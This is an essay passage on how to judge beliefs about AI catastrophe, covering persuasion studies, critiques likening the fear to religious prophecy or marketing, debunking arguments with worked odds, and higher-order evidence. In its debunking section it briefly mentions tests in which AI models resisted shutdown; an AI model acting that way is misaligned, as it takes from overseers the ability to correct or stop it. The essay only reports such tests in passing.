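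Behaviour can change for different reasons than opinions do, so it is not necessarily a better test of sincerity. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models persuade people in Britain to sign real petitions. The signing rate was 13 percentage points higher in one experiment and 20 in the other than among people who had talked to an AI about something neutral. The approaches that most increased support for the petitions were not the ones that most increased signing. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures. If participants can donate to an AI safety charity, researchers should therefore treat the donations as a separate result, not as a more honest measure of belief.

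Dropout is hardest to deal with when it differs between groups. Suppose 90 of every 100 placebo readers return after a month, compared with 80 of every 100 who read the vivid essay, perhaps because the essay frightened ten away. The economist David Lee published a way to allow for this in 2009. Researchers compare the groups twice, first without the ten returning placebo readers whose stated probability rose most, then without the ten whose probability rose least. The two results give a range for the essay's effect among people who would have returned whichever text they read. If the whole range is above zero, the difference in dropout is unlikely to explain the effect.

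This method assumes that the essay never makes anyone more likely to return for the follow-up survey. The range can also be too wide to be useful, so preventing dropout is better. Keeping the survey short, sending a reminder and paying more for completing it should all help.

### A checklist for published studies

- Did chance decide who read which text, and did the comparison group read a placebo text?
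- Did the researchers vary the argument and the presentation separately?
- If they call an argument flawed, who judged it, and did believers and sceptics agree?
- How many different texts represent each condition, and does the analysis allow for differences between them?
- Did independent raters compare the texts' length, claims, certainty and quality of writing?
- If the study reports a change in discernment, did it test the interaction, and with enough people?
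- Did participants give a probability of catastrophe, or only say how worried or interested they were?
- How many people did the researchers exclude from each group after they had read the text?
- Did the researchers measure belief again later, and did similar numbers return from each group?
- Did they preregister their main comparison before seeing the results?

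## Does it count against a belief that framing or worldview produced it?

Knowing why someone fears AI catastrophe can't show that the fear is mistaken. But if they would have been afraid whether or not the danger was real, their fear is almost no evidence about AI. Critics usually explain the fear either as a repetition of religious prophecies about the end of the world or as something that helps companies sell their products. Both explanations contain some truth, but neither shows that people would be just as afraid if AI were safe.

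### The comparison with religious prophecy

An early version of this comparison concerned people who welcomed intelligent machines. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) compared popular science writing on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. Both expressed alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and a belief that people would be transformed to live in it. In the AI version, people would copy their minds into machines and become immortal.

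In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to people who fear AI. Thelot says apocalyptic prophecies begin with a corrupt world and a warning, move through suffering to a threat to humanity's survival, and end with a rescue and a perfect society. In the AI version, the suffering includes mass unemployment, the threat is a machine with the wrong goals, and the rescuers are the researchers who align it. Thelot concludes that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy".

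Similarity alone doesn't justify that conclusion, but a bad track record might. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds secular failures, such as the prediction that overpopulation would cause mass starvation and the collapse of society. If people predict doom whatever the technology, one more prediction is weak evidence of danger. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student paper, reports 95 per cent confidence that the religious parallel exists and should make the warnings less credible, but uncertainty about how much.

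The answer depends on which earlier predictions are similar enough to those of AI catastrophe to count. The post *The AI messiah* compares fear of AI with claims that a god-like being is coming who will bring heaven on earth if people prepare and destroy them if they don't. Such claims have rarely been right. A commenter suggested other comparisons, such as a physicist warning about atomic weapons in 1942, or an Aztec scout reporting in 1519 that strangers had landed in giant boats. In *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo counts only predictions that many relevant experts supported, such as warnings about the hole in the ozone layer. The hole was real, and countries cooperated to deal with it.

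These examples show that alarming predictions can be right, but not how often they are, because people chose most of them knowing how they turned out. The list of failures is biased in a different way, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

Moynihan gives the fullest reply in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, accepting that the resemblance is real and pointing out that medieval theologians worried about an all-powerful God whom no moral rule could bind, much as people now worry about superintelligence. Philosophers have disagreed about what such a resemblance implies. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress was Christian hope in disguise, and that people therefore had no right to present it as rational. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people had developed the idea partly because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive.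 He argued that they then stretched it too far by using it to answer questions that religion had taught them to ask, such as what history is for.

Blumenberg argues that a religious inheritance can explain why people exaggerate an idea without discrediting the idea itself. Moynihan applies this to AI and recommends caution about claims that resemble religious ones, especially the hope that a well-designed superintelligence would settle every question for good. Moynihan also argues that extinction is quite unlike an apocalypse, which completes the moral order of the universe. After extinction, the universe carries on with nobody left to care about it. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone therefore isn't predicting the perfect society that ends Thelot's story.

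AI's enthusiasts can sound religious too. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's manifesto, which repeats "we believe" like a creed. Yet Andreessen also dismisses the fear of catastrophe as religious speculation. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his reasons, including that nobody can test the claims of catastrophe and that they describe a machine clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. These objections are better than pointing out a resemblance to religion, because they address the content of the argument and would need an answer even without that resemblance.

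### The advertising argument

The best version of the advertising argument accepts that the warnings may be sincere. When Coxon resigned, he insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio replies that a sincere warning can still help to sell the product. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public while AI was very expensive to build and its business model was still speculative. Investors had to believe that the technology was extraordinarily powerful, and a technology that could wipe out civilisation could presumably also do routine office work.

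Several other writers made a similar case that autumn. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) says that insiders who warn of extinction are also claiming that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thinks the stories win press coverage as well as impress investors. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls this "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power, and complains that journalists repeat the numbers without asking for evidence. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that the executives' beliefs hardly matter and that their warnings were convenient because they came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in schools was growing.

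There is little evidence that the warnings help sales. Lennard notes that AI shares had fallen in the days around the September warnings, which suggests they didn't work as advertising, although a few days of share prices prove little. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, so the companies seem to make a more ordinary pitch in their paid advertising. They may tell customers one thing and investors another, but showing this would require evidence that the warnings made investors more willing to pay.

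Many of the people giving warnings have no AI product to sell. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and civil society groups' members signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside AI executives. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Such people may still gain attention, grants or book sales, but so can prominent sceptics.

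Even if the warnings were proven profitable, the danger could still be real. Locksmiths profit from warning people about burglary, which is a real risk. Salon (2024) makes the more serious charge that the loudest people warning of doom did more than anyone to start and sustain the race to build advanced AI. Religion News Service suggests this could happen because fear of extinction convinces enthusiasts that they must spend even more to make AI safe. If this is right, it is a good reason to criticise what the people giving the warnings did, and they have made any real danger worse. But it gives no reason to think AI is harmless.

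### Scepticism has causes too

Comfort, income and dislike of the people giving the warnings could all make someone sceptical. It is more comforting to believe that one's children will grow old than that they may not. An investor in AI would lose money if governments halted development, and a writer whose readers distrust the technology industry might lose some of them by agreeing with its executives. Others find people who talk about doomsday irritating.

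*Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) discusses a case in which such pressures were fatal. The day before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation to delay, managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price recommends treating it as a danger sign when you look down on a messenger because you dislike the message.

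Critics therefore have to apply the same rule to believers and sceptics, even if evidence shows that the pressures on one group are stronger. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. If that is true, it applies equally to an industry researcher who says there is nothing to worry about.

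### From the genetic fallacy to debunking

The genetic fallacy is rejecting or accepting a claim merely because of its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene behaves, not because of how Kekulé thought of it. Someone who started worrying about AI after watching *The Terminator* could likewise be right, even though a film prompted the worry.

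The origin of a belief is sometimes relevant, because some causes are also reasons. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of thinking that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that the baby is called Owen. The memory both produces the belief and supports it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. If you had picked the name at random, you would have formed the same belief, but the name wouldn't have supported it.

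A sound debunking argument therefore has to show that the process behind a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true. How much this matters is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a reader gives AI catastrophe a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then reads a book that convinces them it is coming. Suppose also that books like this one convince 60 per cent of readers when their central claim is true and 55 per cent when it is false. Being convinced then multiplies the odds by 60 ÷ 55, or about 1.09, and the reader's 10 per cent should become about 10.8 per cent. Other success rates give different results:

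| Readers convinced if the claim is true | Readers convinced if it is false | Odds multiplied by | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| 60% | 55% | 1.09 | 10.8% |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 10% |
| 55% | 60% | 0.92 | 9.2% |

A reader the book fails to convince learns just as little. In the second row, 40 per cent of readers remain unconvinced if the claim is true and 45 per cent if it is false, so an unconvinced reader should lower their probability that the claim is true from 10 per cent to about 9.

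Scott Alexander describes the third row in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric theories of ancient history and found them obviously correct, then thought the same of the rebuttals, and of the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Other eccentrics were nearly as convincing, although their theories contradicted one another. Alexander decided that his sense of being convinced was worthless in ancient history, and that he should believe the professors. This is sensible when the professors agree, but less useful for AI catastrophe, where there are experts who know the arguments and whose estimates still differ more than a hundredfold.

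Nobody can measure these percentages directly for extinction, because there is only one future. Researchers could estimate them from books about questions that events have since settled, or from experiments on discernment. Until they do, a critic who says a book would have convinced people anyway is guessing at the number in the second column.

The calculation also applies only to the fact that the reader was convinced, and doesn't change how good the book's argument is. If the argument relies on tests in which AI models resisted shutdown, the reader can look up the tests, and strong results may justify multiplying the odds by much more than 1.09. Multiplying by 1.09 as well would count the same argument twice, because that argument produced the conviction. The reader needs better checks than rereading the book and finding it convincing again: a plain summary, the best published reply and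 the original test results.

The same reasoning applies to worldview. Someone who would fear AI less if they had grown up elsewhere might also not believe in evolution, so that alone doesn't count against either belief. A critic has to show that the person's background made them worse at judging the evidence, and didn't simply give them more of it.

### What a reader should do

Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for evidence about how well someone has reasoned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard example of a pilot named Aisha, who works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her calculation is correct, but she then realises that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations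 right only half the time. This gives her a reason to distrust her answer, even though her altitude isn't evidence about the fuel itself.

Philosophers disagree about what Aisha should believe. "Steadfasters" say she should ignore the altitude, because her instruments do show enough fuel. "Level-splitters" say she should stay confident about the fuel while doubting that her evidence supports this. Others say she should lower her confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes one approach, which is to treat yourself as a measuring instrument and be only as confident as you expect to be reliable. For Aisha, that means 50 per cent. *Respecting All The Evidence* defends a related principle, on which both the instruments and the altitude affect what she should believe.

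For someone who has just read a frightening book, lowering confidence seems the best of these policies. The philosopher Sophie Horowitz points out that if Aisha may keep trusting her answers, she could count them all as correct over several flights and conclude that the altitude never affected her. A reader would make the same mistake by reasoning that a book predicting catastrophe can't have misled them because catastrophe is likely. So would a sceptic who reasoned that years of jokes about doomsday cults can't have affected their judgment because catastrophe is absurd.

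Lowering confidence in a judgment doesn't mean adopting the opposite one. Suppose a book raises one reader's stated probability from 10 to 40 per cent, while mockery of believers lowers another's from 10 to 1. If both check and neither finds a good reason for the change, both should return to about 10. They can also ask someone else to check. Hypoxia gives Aisha a reason to doubt her calculation, but a colleague on the ground with the same charts has no such reason. Similarly, a friend who reads only a plain version of the argument can assess it without being swayed by the book's storytelling.

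Disagreement is another source of higher-order evidence. Conciliationists hold that when someone equally informed and competent disagrees with you, you should become less confident, unless you have an independent reason to distrust them. By that standard, the sceptics and believers who spent weeks debating AI risk in 2023 should probably have moved much closer together than they did. Other philosophers think one side may sometimes stay confident. Both camps agree that you can discount an opponent's view if you have good reason to think they are biased.

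*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) examines what counts as a good reason to discount someone's opinion as biased. "I'm right, so you must be biased" is not a good reason, because anyone could use it to dismiss everyone who disagrees with them. You have a better reason to discount a father's opinion that his son played best in a music contest. Parents tend to overrate their children, and this doesn't depend on your own view of the performance. But that reason no longer holds if he judges such contests professionally and has trained himself to avoid favouritism.

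An AI executive who owns shares in the company resembles the father. To discount the executive's warning, critics need to show that owning shares tends to make people exaggerate this danger, since it might equally make them play it down. Critics also have to consider anything that might offset the bias, such as the executive having given the same warning before there were any shares to own. Ballantyne concludes that people can dismiss opponents as biased less often than they would like, and should judge their own biases by the same methods. That is hard to do, as the psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues found in 2002 when people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American.

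### What communicators owe their audience

Communicators face a difficult choice when a less accurate frame persuades more people. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider said in 1989 that scientists who wanted public support had to offer frightening scenarios and leave out some of their doubts. He said each scientist had to balance being effective against being honest, and he hoped they could be both.

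Suppose a campaigner thinks the evidence supports a 5 per cent chance of AI catastrophe, and the audience starts at 1 per cent. A careful briefing would raise the audience's estimate to 3 per cent, and a lurid story would raise it to 20. The story is more persuasive but leaves people much further from what the campaigner believes than the briefing does. The case is harder if the story would raise the estimate to 6 per cent, which is closer to 5 than the briefing's 3.

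Even then, there are good reasons to prefer the briefing. People who believe something because of a story won't know which new evidence should change their minds. If they later learn that the story was misleading, they may reject the sound argument along with it. Jones thinks that inflated claims have already left the public unsure what to believe. The campaigner's 5 per cent may also be wrong, and a sceptic who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent could use the same reasoning to justify ridicule.

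Price's main principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This also weakens the case for exaggeration, because if a 5 per cent chance of extinction is already a good reason to act, we don't need to pretend it is 20. The usual objection is that anyone could use the principle to demand action by inventing a terrible enough threat. Price answers that estimates for AI are far from tiny, but that reply is weaker than it sounds, because the format of the question can change people's estimates enormously.

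Stories and analogies can still be honest. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on parables and a long story about a fictional AI called Sable where readers would expect evidence. A parable can make a premise easier to understand, but it can't show that the premise is true. Writers who use one should tell readers which parts are illustration and what evidence supports the rest. They should also be careful with plots that are popular because they are familiar. One commenter on *The AI messiah* suspected that people neglect a less dramatic possibility, in which many AI systems gradually make humans economically unnecessary, because it is more complicated than a story about a single hostile machine.

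Choosing which true things to emphasise is harder to judge, as with the Seismic Foundation's advice to campaign on everyday harms as a way of preventing catastrophe. One useful test, from the philosopher Sissela Bok's 1978 book *Lying*, is whether you could defend the choice openly to the people it affects. A group that cares about jobs and says it also wants to prevent extinction would pass, but one that hides its main aim because voters might find it strange would probably fail.

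Sceptical communicators have the same obligations. Price criticises a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and compared it to a magician's sleight of hand, even though leading AI scientists shared the concern. Comparing these scientists to conjurors or prophets may win over readers who already dislike them, but the editors should still have given those readers an answer to the scientists' argument.
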